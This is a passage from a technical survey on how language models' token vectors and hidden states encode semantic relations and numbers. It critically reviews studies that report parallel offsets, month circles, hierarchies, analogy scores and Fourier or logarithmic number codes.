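Jiang and colleagues give an example of a different problem that does break the pattern. The example has three concepts, and the training contexts determine only the first two. The offsets for the second concept are then parallel among tokens with the same value of the first concept, but not across different values. Adding more kinds of contexts separates the concepts. Similarly, if too few contexts connect royal words with job titles, gender offsets in a real model might be parallel within each group but not between the two.

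The predictions of real models also only approximately match each other and the text the models learn from. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so it can't exactly match text in which some continuations are impossible. The theorem for identical predictions doesn't show how similar the geometry of two models must be when their predictions are nearly identical.

A small average difference in predictions can hide large differences for rare tokens. Suppose two models agree except that one gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and the other ten in a million. The KL divergence from the first model's distribution to the second's is only about 0.000007 nats, but the token's log-odds against any other token differ by 2.3. A pair of rare tokens could therefore have very different offsets in the two models. Testing for this requires comparing log-odds token by token.

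### When the statistics require a curve

For some concepts, parallel offsets would be wrong even with perfect data and unlimited dimensions. Karkada and colleagues show this for months. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year and decreases roughly exponentially with that distance. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

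A co-occurrence matrix with this pattern has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, so plotting the months on the first two principal components gives a circle. The remaining components are faster waves, which add ripples. If the association falls by a factor of e every three months, the circle accounts for about 56 percent of the variance of the month vectors.

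Moving to the next month then has no fixed offset. The table gives the cosines between two such offsets under the same assumption:

| Offsets compared | First two components | All components |
|---|---|---|
| April to May, May to June | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| April to May, July to August | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| April to May, October to November | −1.00 | −0.05 |

On the circle, the offset from one month to the next turns by 30 degrees each month. With all components included, the offsets are nearly perpendicular. In both cases the twelve offsets add up to zero, because they lead back to the starting month. A test that averages offsets would therefore find no direction, even though the relation is regular. A matrix that rotates each pair of waves by the right angle would map every month to the next, so the relation is linear in a broader sense, the same one that applies to A_q in the all-or-none theorem.

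Historical years don't repeat, so their curve is open. The theory still predicts waves, but with different frequencies because the curve has ends. In the first two components, the years form a bent line. Even the first component is not quite linear in the year, because its wave reaches its highest and lowest points before the ends of the curve.

A linear probe can still recover position from such a curve by taking a weighted sum of its wave components. For a long cycle with many evenly spaced words, a probe on the first two components explains 61 percent of the variance in position, and a probe on the first 20 explains 94 percent. High accuracy from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the vectors lie along a line.

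Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They repeatedly trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the rest, varying the number of components. The training error fell roughly as predicted. The test error peaked at around 60 components, when the probe had as many inputs as training examples and could fit those examples perfectly without learning a general rule.

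The same shapes appeared in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January", with some visible deviations. The years of the two world wars bent the curve of the Wikipedia vectors, because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma, years with the same final digits had similar hidden states because the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. For the word vectors, the theory predicted the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves well, but usually got their overall size wrong. It assumes that the co-occurrence matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

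The circle of months also doesn't depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues removed all information about co-occurrence between months and built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest of a 25,000-word matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with the months preserve the pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

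These proofs also apply only to word vectors, which can't adapt to context as hidden states do. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of Gemma's hidden states for the months became more circular from layer to layer.

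## Testing token vectors for semantic relations

Theory predicts parallel offsets for a concept such as gender and a circle for the months, but only measurement can show whether a particular model's tables contain these patterns. This requires no prompts because both tables consist of weights, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out.

### Running the test

1. Choose the table. W_U suits questions about predictions, and W_E suits questions about what the first layer receives. In an untied model, test both.
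2. Pick word pairs that express one relation. Both words should be single tokens with the same spacing and capitalization, and no word should appear in two pairs, because shared words make offsets overlap.
3. Subtract the average row from every row. This leaves the offsets unchanged, but it affects which tokens count as nearest neighbours.
4. Compute the offset Δ_i = y_i − x_i for each pair, and average the cosine between Δ_i and Δ_j over all pairs of offsets.
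5. Keep the first words in place, reassign the second words at random, and repeat step 4 many times.
6. Average the offsets of most of the pairs, add the result to the first word of each remaining pair, and rank the vocabulary by cosine. Compare this with the ranking that the first word gives on its own.

The choice in step 1 affects how far a result generalizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the distances between the same 20,000 tokens across models of different sizes. In the untied Llama 3 models, these distances correlated strongly in W_U but not in W_E. A relation found in one model's W_E may therefore be missing from the W_E of a larger model in the same family.

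The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) from 2016 is a common source of word pairs. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), which adapts BATS for hidden states, describes it as having 40 relations with 50 pairs each. The relations fall into four groups: inflection ("walk" to "walked"), derivation, encyclopedic knowledge and lexical semantics.

In step 4, the size of the agreement between offsets matters more than its statistical significance. Fifty unrelated offsets in 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so even an average of 0.01 would be statistically significant. A modest average can still yield a useful direction. If offsets of equal length have an average cosine of 0.1, the mean of 40 of them has an expected cosine of about 0.29 with a new one, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each pair.

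Step 5 distinguishes an offset shared by individual word pairs from an average difference between two groups of words. In the four-word model, the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both (0, 2). If we pair "man" with "queen" and "king" with "woman" instead, the offsets are (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The cosine between the offsets falls from 1 to 0, but their average is still (0, 2). Shuffling never changes the average offset because it equals the mean of the second words' vectors minus the mean of the first words' vectors.

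An average offset from countries to capitals therefore shows only that the table separates countries from cities, not which city belongs to which country. That information has to come from the country's own vector, so step 6 must test whether the method finds the right partner.

Park and colleagues' held-out test on LLaMA-2 used random word pairs as its baseline. That baseline suits a concept such as gender, where the direction only has to separate male words from female ones, but it would not show that a model's token vectors match France with Paris specifically.

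### How the analogy score can mislead

Mikolov and colleagues made the offset test famous in 2013 with word2vec and earlier neural word vectors. For example, the test computes king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector is closest to the result. This example, with the answer "queen", became the standard illustration of linear structure in word vectors.

The usual scoring rule forbids the three input words as answers. Linzen (2016) and Rogers and colleagues (2017) criticized this rule and showed that nearest neighbours alone can solve many items. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that without the rule, offset methods often return one of the input words. It also distinguishes the score for completing an analogy from the cosine between two offsets, which step 4 measures.

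A small example shows how an analogy can succeed without any shared offset. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. "King" and "queen" have a cosine of 0.3, as do "man" and "woman", and "woman" and "girl". All other cosines are zero. The offset from "king" to "queen" is then perpendicular to the offset from "man" to "woman", so there is no common gender direction. The query still gives these cosines:

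| Word | Cosine with king − man + woman |
|---|---|
| king | 0.65 |
| woman | 0.45 |
| queen | 0.19 |
| girl | 0.19 |
| man | −0.45 |

With the input words included, "king" wins. With them excluded, "queen" ties for first place, only because it resembles "king".

Guha ran the same query on the embedding matrix of a language model. After he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 nearest tokens, but "queen" was not first. He suggests that vector arithmetic is imprecise, but takes the presence of the two words as evidence that models encode semantic relations as directions.

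The result doesn't support that reading over a simpler one, because the example above produces the same two words without a gender direction. In 2,048 dimensions, unrelated tokens typically have cosines of about 0.02, and few out of 50,000 would exceed 0.1, so a cosine of 0.19 is enough to put "queen" near the top. "Girl" is an obvious neighbour of "woman" but isn't the correct answer to the analogy.

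The king − man + woman example supports Guha's reading only if "queen" ranks higher for that sum than for "king" alone, "king" plus "woman", or "king" plus an unrelated offset. The same must hold for many word pairs, since a single example can succeed or fail by chance.

### Scores for different relations

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, tested 13 models on BATS and included the nearest-neighbour baseline. The candidate answers were about 80,000 words, or 50,000 to 60,000 for the two older methods, and the input words were excluded. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct answers from the offset method, and the second comes from simply returning the word closest to one input word:

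| Model | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 77.5 / 39.4 | 31.9 / 19.6 | 13.7 / 6.8 | 6.2 / 6.6 |
| GloVe | 72.0 / 32.4 | 35.1 / 12.4 | 26.2 / 13.2 | 6.0 / 6.2 |
| OpenAI ADA-002 | 76.1 / 27.6 | 67.7 / 13.4 | 11.5 / 3.8 | 9.7 / 9.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.0 / 13.0 | 27.1 / 11.8 | 5.5 / 5.4 | 2.3 / 2.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.9 / 10.0 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 1.1 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 1.6 |

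The encyclopedic group includes capitals and male–female pairs, and the lexical group includes hypernyms, which are more general terms such as "bird" for "owl". Word2vec's offsets clearly help with inflection, but it would get half of its 77.5 percent score without them. The offsets add nothing for lexical relations. In LLaMA3-8B, the offset method does worse than the baseline in all four groups.

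These scores don't show that LLaMA's token tables lack offsets. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model one word at a time and used the final hidden state, averaging over tokens if the word had several. LLaMA uses that state only to predict the next token, so it may contain little of what distinguishes the current word from similar ones. ADA-002, by contrast, was built to produce embeddings.

A different choice of vectors greatly improves results on LLaMA-2. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) put the same short phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" before cities and countries. They took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer and multiplied it by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads. These heads copy word meanings from earlier in a text, so the matrix should keep the information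 they use and suppress the rest.

This raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 47 to 80 percent. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five examples. Accuracy also improved for family pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt". For inflection, the arithmetic worked better with a matrix from attention heads that copy the literal token, which is consistent with the idea that meaning and spelling occupy different parts of the hidden state. Keeping only 256 of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

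Feucht and colleagues chose answers only from the words in each task, so chance accuracy is much higher than in Mahajan and colleagues' test and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. However, they allowed the input words as answers, which made the test harder, and many of the errors on inflection were input words.

None of these experiments compares relation types across W_E and W_U in one untied model. Park and colleagues' LLaMA-2 results remain better evidence of shared offsets in W_U than any of the analogy scores. Running the six steps on both matrices of a model such as Llama 3 8B would provide the missing comparison. Inflection seems the most likely relation to differ between them, because the model uses W_U to select the word form that fits the preceding text, but uses W_E only to identify a form already in the text.

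### Categories and hierarchies

Some relations can't be represented by a single offset between token vectors. If the same offset led from "likely" to "unlikely" and from "unlikely" back to "likely", it would equal its own negative, so it would be zero and the two words would have identical vectors. Hypernymy is a less obvious case. "Bird" is to "animal" as "tree" is to "plant", but "fish" is also an animal, and if the same offset led from both "bird" and "fish" to "animal", then "bird" and "fish" would have identical vectors.

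For this reason, Park and colleagues (2025) gave each category its own vector. In their account, the vector for "bird" equals the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows the category. They also represent a set of categories by the shape whose corners are the category vectors. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this shape as a convex polytope, typically a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart). Finding a simplex is weak evidence for the account, because almost any 2,049 points in 2,048 dimensions form one.

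Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the orthogonality test on the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. For each parent category p and child category c, they computed

cos(ℓ_c − ℓ_p, ℓ_p)

where ℓ is the category's vector. The values clustered near zero for true parents and lay far from zero for shuffled ones. They then built artificial word vectors using only the assumption that words close together in WordNet, a database of word meanings, occur together more often. These vectors gave much the same result, so the pattern in Gemma need not come from a mechanism for representing hierarchies.

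The test may be even weaker than that, because a child's words are also among its parent's. Suppose category vectors were plain averages, and a parent had two equally large children with averages a and b. The parent's vector would be p = (a + b)/2, so

(a − p) · p = (|a|² − |b|²)/4

This is zero whenever a and b have the same length, even if both categories are nonsense. If a wrong parent were perpendicular to the child and had the same length, the cosine would be −0.71. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but the algebra may explain why invented categories also passed their test.

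In Nava and Wyart's fit, each extra step between two words in the WordNet tree multiplies their association by about 0.29. They predict that the first principal component of the word vectors should therefore depend only on a word's depth in the tree. The next should separate the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones should separate finer branches, such as birds and fish.

To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, using only words that are single tokens in Gemma and have one sense among the candidates. They compared the first k principal directions in the data, U_k, with the predicted ones, V_k:

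g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

The score is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and k/15 on average if they are unrelated. Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above versions with shuffled words, for trees about organisms, cognition and a wide range of other topics.

The shuffled baseline is fair because it changes only which word each vector belongs to. However, the test mainly shows that similarity decreases with distance in the tree. Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the organization "is not driven by" its usefulness to the model goes further than their evidence. Word statistics can produce the pattern, but a transformer might still use it, and training might then strengthen it.

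The fitted model also explains why hypernyms do so badly in analogy tests. In this model, the offset from "animal" to "bird" and the offset from "plant" to "tree" have a cosine of only 0.03. The offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "fish" have a cosine of 0.35, but they share a word. A table can therefore represent a hierarchy well and still fail step 4 completely.

### Concepts as combinations of attributes

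*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes concepts by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and a word has the attribute if its vector's projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. The concepts form a lattice, so any two have a meet (the most general concept that falls under both) and a join (the most specific concept that covers both).

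The paper proves that such a lattice exists, but one exists for any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, including a table built from random directions. The evidence therefore has to come from how well the directions recover real attributes. With Llama 3.1 8B and animal concepts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.5 percent, compared with 63.7 for a baseline using average embeddings and 45.3 for random directions. For predicting which concept falls under which, the scores were 77.1, 66.7 and 47.3, respectively. Scores were lower for abstract concepts.

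This is reasonable evidence that linear probes can recover attributes, but not that token vectors contain them, because the probed vectors are last-layer hidden states averaged over tokens and synonyms. The attribute labels also came from GPT-4o, so the scores partly measure agreement between two language models.

The evidence for the lattice operations is less convincing. The method ranked the correct WordNet terms higher than the baselines did, but its top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which are wolves. One reason may be that the scoring formula takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute, which keeps only the attributes that "dog" and "wolf" share. That would suit the join better, because a concept under both words needs every attribute that either one has.

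To adapt this test to token vectors, one could train the same attribute probes on rows of W_U and test them on words left out of training. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would show how much a probe can achieve by fitting noise.

### Rotations instead of translations

Besides the cycle of months, a rotation can represent opposites, which an offset can't. A half-turn takes "likely" to "unlikely" and back again.

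Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, use rotations to predict how a change such as negation moves a sentence's embedding. They study embeddings of fixed length, which lie on a sphere. For each pair of original and changed sentences, they rotate the original's embedding onto a fixed reference direction and apply the same rotation to the change between the two embeddings. They average these rotated changes over many pairs. To predict the embedding of a new sentence's negation, they rotate the average change back to that sentence's position and move along the sphere.

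Across three embedding models and seven languages, the predicted vectors for negated sentences had an average cosine of 0.788 with the real ones. A negated sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the two may already have similar embeddings. Judging the result therefore requires comparing it with the cosine between the original and negated sentences' embeddings. The experiment used embeddings of whole sentences, so it doesn't show that rotations relate the rows of W_E or W_U.

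One could fit a single rotation to the training pairs of token vectors with the Procrustes method and compare it with the average offset on held-out pairs. Held-out pairs are necessary because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million free parameters, while an offset has 2,048. If the vectors within each list of words are nearly perpendicular to one another and equally long, a rotation can match 40 pairs almost perfectly even when the pairing is random.

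### Relations that appear only in hidden states

A relation may be missing from both the embedding and unembedding matrices but present a few layers into the model. Many words consist of several tokens, so they have no single row to test, and early layers have to combine the pieces. A token such as "put" may be present or past tense, and the model needs context to determine which. MLPs can also take information that a token vector encodes nonlinearly and make it linear.

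In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) trained probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, to predict a word's inflection and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. They ran whole sentences through the models and took the hidden state at the last token of each word. In English, linear probes for inflection were about 90 to 100 percent accurate at all depths. Lexeme accuracy began at 80 to 100 percent in English and declined in later layers, while in Turkish it fell from 95 to 25 percent.

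Inflection is therefore readable from the start. Information about inflection and word identity changes differently with depth. To complete "walk is to walked as jump is to …", a vector has to preserve both the past tense and the identity of "jump". A later layer could keep a consistent past-tense direction and still fail the analogy because it no longer distinguishes "jumped" from other past-tense verbs. Offset agreement can then be high at a layer where analogy scores are low.

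Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label as a control. Inflection probes beat this control by 40 to 60 percentage points, but lexeme probes barely beat it. This is unsurprising, since a probe that recognizes the form "walked" can match it to either its lexeme or its random label. Lexeme accuracy may also have fallen partly because the probe had to choose among many more classes. Adding the average difference between two inflections usually changed the probe's prediction, but Li and Subramani didn't measure whether the model's text changed too.

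Relations that a text states for the first time are a clearer case, because no table of token vectors could contain them. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave models descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The same objects could have different positions in another description. Each prompt ended with a list of the objects in a fixed order, and the researchers read the hidden states from this list so that the distance between words in the description couldn't reveal how the objects were related.

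Their probe learns a linear map into a space where the distance between two objects represents the number of relations separating them, and the direction from one to the other represents the type of relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, performance peaked around layers 12 to 15 of 32. The rank correlation with the correct structure reached about 0.80 for distance and 0.50 to 0.70 for type, while the correlations for a model with random weights stayed near zero. Performance dropped as the descriptions included more objects, especially for relation type.

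In family trees, the probe could partly identify the type of relation in the earliest layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the names, whose token vectors probably encode gender. Someone named "Amelia" is more likely to be a mother than a father, but the model needs the text to determine whose mother she is.

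## Testing number tokens for a line, a logarithmic scale or circles

Numbers allow a stricter test than words, because we know exactly how any two numbers relate. If a table of token vectors stored integers evenly along a line, the offset from "3" to "4" would equal the offset from "57" to "58". Researchers have reported lines, logarithmic scales and circles, sometimes in the same model. Many of these reports are compatible, because the studies used different number ranges, probes and tokenizers.

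### Three codes for an integer

A line gives the integer n the coordinate n. A logarithmic scale gives it log₂ n, so every doubling covers the same distance. A circle of period T gives it two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), so numbers that differ by a multiple of T land on the same point. The three codes put the same pairs of numbers at very different distances:

| Pair | Line | Logarithmic scale | Circle of period 10 |
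|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 9 and 19 | 10 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 90 and 100 | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |

A circle of period 10 records only the last digit. A circle of period 100 separates all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart. A model can use both, taking the approximate value from the period-100 circle and the last digit from the period-10 circle.

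Suppose a table contains only the circle of period 10, and we fit a linear regression that predicts the number n from the two coordinates. Over 0 to 9, n has a variance of 8.25 and the regression explains 5.24 of it, or 63 percent. Over 0 to 99 it still explains 5.24, but the variance of n is 833, so the share falls to 0.6 percent. A good linear fit over a short range therefore doesn't show that the number tokens lie along a line.

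Slower waves cause the same problem on longer ranges. Over 0 to 99, a single half-wave, cos(πn/99), explains 98 percent of the variance of n. Logarithms are also hard to tell from lines over a short range. A linear regression on log₂ n explains 99 percent of the variance of n between 100 and 199, but it predicts about 410 when n is 900.

A linear classifier can succeed where linear regression fails. The ten points on the circle of period 10 are the corners of a regular polygon. If the classifier has one weight vector pointing at each corner, the correct last digit gets the highest score for every number. Anyone reporting that "a linear probe" worked or failed on numbers should therefore specify whether it was a classifier or a regression.

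### Recovering exact values from the input table

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, so each number has only one vector. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each class, so it can't predict a number it wasn't trained on.

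Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by computing the weights for each number from a fixed list of sine and cosine values. For a token vector x, the score of the integer i is

(W_out s_i) · (W_in x)

where s_i lists the values of the waves at i, and training fits the two matrices. W_in reduces the token vector to 100 dimensions. Because W_out is the same for all integers, the probe can also score integers left out of training.

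In 20-fold cross-validation, this probe recovered the exact integer with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model. It consistently beat a linear regression, a regression on a logarithmic scale and a probe based on binary digits. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on a table with shuffled rows.

Exact recovery is a hard test for a regression. Over 0 to 999, a regression that explains 99.99 percent of the variance still has a typical error of about 3, so its predictions would round to the right integer only about 14 percent of the time. The linear probes' poor scores therefore show that the probes are imprecise, but don't show that the table lacks information about size. The folds were also random, so most held-out numbers had close neighbours in the training set. The result therefore shows that the probe can predict numbers between those it was trained on, which is easier than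 extending the pattern to a new range.

These results also apply to W_U in the tied 1B and 3B Llama 3 models, but in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 they concern only W_E.

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B had number vectors with little wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. The model still got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so a model can add well without a sinusoidal code in its input table.

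Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether a model makes more mistakes with numbers that the probe misreads. In Llama 3 1B, the misread tokens were 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition test used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could occur, and it occurs in 0.4 percent of pairs. But 4.6 percent of the addition errors involved a misread number, more than ten times the share expected from the pairs. In subtraction, misread numbers occurred in 0.6 percent of pairs and 0.39 percent of errors, so the model did not make more mistakes with them.

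They then adjusted the four vectors until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these tokens fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and the rate on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. In a tied model, such an edit can affect both how the model represents a number as an input and how it scores that number as a possible answer, so the result doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

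### The same code across models and layers

A follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the same three families. Distances between number tokens were more similar across models than distances between other tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies for number tokens were also the same in every model's input table. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave a perfect match, so the match is uninformative by itself. The comparison with other tokens is more useful, because their 63 strongest frequencies matched much less across models.

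They also trained probes on hidden states from every layer of six models, using ordinary texts, including medical and cooking texts. The test numbers didn't occur in training. A version of the sinusoidal probe that learns its own frequencies was more than 80 percent accurate at most layers, and most of the lower scores came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary text.

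A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The code may persist in the residual stream once written, so this result doesn't show that every layer uses it.

The 2025 comparison's claim that the code is nearly universal applies only to the models it tested, which had at most 30 billion parameters. This limit excluded OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

For numbers with several tokens, Štefánik and colleagues found that the hidden state at the last token identified the preceding token with 99 percent accuracy but almost never identified the fifth token back. The tuned lens recovered about 50 percent at best, which is unsurprising because it is trained to match next-token predictions.

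### Which codes models compute with

Most experiments on this question date from 2024 and early 2025 and used models that are now old and small. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7 percent accuracy. They multiplied the output of each attention module and MLP by W_U. The resulting logits rose and fell in waves across all the number tokens, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 as well as much longer ones.

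Such waves appear if the rows of W_U contain circles. Suppose the row for n holds its positions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and h holds the positions of 108, the answer to 15 + 93. The logit of n is then

cos(2π(n − 108)/2) + cos(2π(n − 108)/5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/10)

This is 3 for 108 but only 0.12 for 109. It is also 3 for 98 and 118, so the model needs a slow wave to choose between 98, 108 and 118. A wave of period 520 separates 108 from 118 by only 0.007 at the same strength, so the model would need much stronger slow waves, and its most likely error is exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 percent of the errors made by GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, were multiples of 10, as were 73 percent of Phi-2's.

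To test whether the waves matter, they removed slow or fast waves from the outputs of every attention module, every MLP or both. Here, fast means a period of about 10 or less. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed from | Slow waves | Fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were less than 6. So in this model, the MLPs mainly determine the approximate size of the answer, and attention mainly determines the last digit.

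GPT-2 XL ties W_E and W_U, so the waves that Zhou and colleagues found in its number embeddings are in both. GPT-J and Phi-2 keep the two matrices separate, and their modules also produced wave-like logits. Multiplying by W_U can only produce waves that its number rows already contain, so these logits are indirect evidence of periodic structure in a separate W_U. These studies did not test a separate W_U directly.

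Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit of a number, they trained a probe that maps the state to a point on a circle and reads the digit from the point's angle. The probes recovered all the digits of 91 percent of held-out numbers for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for most other number bases had an accuracy of 20 percent or less.

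A single circle for all 2,000 numbers gave less than 1 percent accuracy. But that test requires an angle accurate to about 0.1 degrees, so it is a poor test of whether the states encode approximate size. Tokenization doesn't explain why Llama's states encode digits, since Llama has one token for each number up to 999, though it may explain this in Mistral, which has one token per digit.

Levy and Geva then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325, for example. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. Edits along a linear probe's direction produced the exact number in under 1 percent of cases. The model therefore appears to use these circles, but probably along with other information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also recovered the digits of a model's answer from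 deeper layers, and linear probes did badly there too.

A combined code comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They fitted the hidden states for 0 to 99 with a line plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a helix. To test the fit, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted state for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. These are the best results over all layers of GPT-J:

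| State inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 | a divided by 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real state | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

The helix preserves most of the information the model uses for addition. A helix fitted to numbers in random order does not, so the result isn't just due to the flexibility of the fit. Principal components work better for the other two tasks, so the states must contain something that the helix leaves out.

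The line adds little to the circles, perhaps because a circle of period 100 already orders most of the range. A larger range would help distinguish the line from that circle, but GPT-J's hidden states change abruptly at 100, where the numbers gain a third digit. The effect also rose sharply after the first layer, so this result about hidden states doesn't carry over directly to W_E.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for days of the week and months in hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to count forward through the week or the year. Co-occurrence patterns can explain why these circles form, as the section on theory described. Štefánik and colleagues left out one month at a time and trained their probe on the other eleven. It placed 11 of the 12 months correctly in all six models,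 and 6 of the 7 days. It always misplaced the first item in the list, even when they reversed the order, so they suspect a flaw in the probe.

A hidden state may lie between Monday and Tuesday on the circle because it represents a time between them, or because the surrounding text has shifted the states of all seven days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities using 49,678 passages that end in a weekday. It ends each passage with each of the seven days in turn and subtracts the average of the seven states from each. This removes any shift the days share, leaving only the differences between them.

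### Evidence for a line or a logarithmic scale

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on hidden states of LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B for numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted log₂ n rather than n, despite the paper's title. The probes explained a very high share of the variance at every layer, but fewer than half of their predictions were within 1 percent of the true number. Small neural networks did no better than the linear probes.

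The high share of variance is weaker evidence than it seems. The data had 1,000 numbers of each length. If those were spread evenly within each length, a probe that used only the number of digits would explain 99 percent of the variance in log₂ n, although its estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of almost two. These models have one token per digit, so the number of tokens gives the number of digits. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions from the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B mainly followed length, while those from the middle layers were much more precise.

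Adding the probe's direction to the middle layers of Mistral 7B made its answers larger in up to 73 percent of cases. This shows that the direction somewhat influences the size of the answer, but the test counted any larger answer as a success.

More recent work also finds logarithmic scales. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced hidden states to one dimension and found that the distance between consecutive numbers shrinks as the numbers grow. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained its probes to predict log₂ n from the last token of each number. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances between hidden states with distances on a logarithmic scale and on a line. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the line.

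However, Cacioli's choice of numbers would have hidden most circles. The test used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and all but one of those above 9 were multiples of 10, which all have the same position on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The test found no need for a periodic component, but this is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

Cacioli's test of whether the model uses the scale is also inconclusive. Moving states along the magnitude direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as moving them along random directions in early layers, but only 1.2 times as much in later layers, where the scale was clearest. The probe used to find the magnitude direction had 4,096 weights but only 26 training numbers, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer, so its direction may not be the one the model uses.

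Token frequency could also explain a logarithmic scale. Cacioli counted six million numbers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as n^(−0.77), so the logarithm of frequency is roughly linear in log n. Lopardo and colleagues' results, described earlier, show that token vectors can encode frequency. A table that encoded frequency would appear to contain a logarithmic number line even if it did not represent size.

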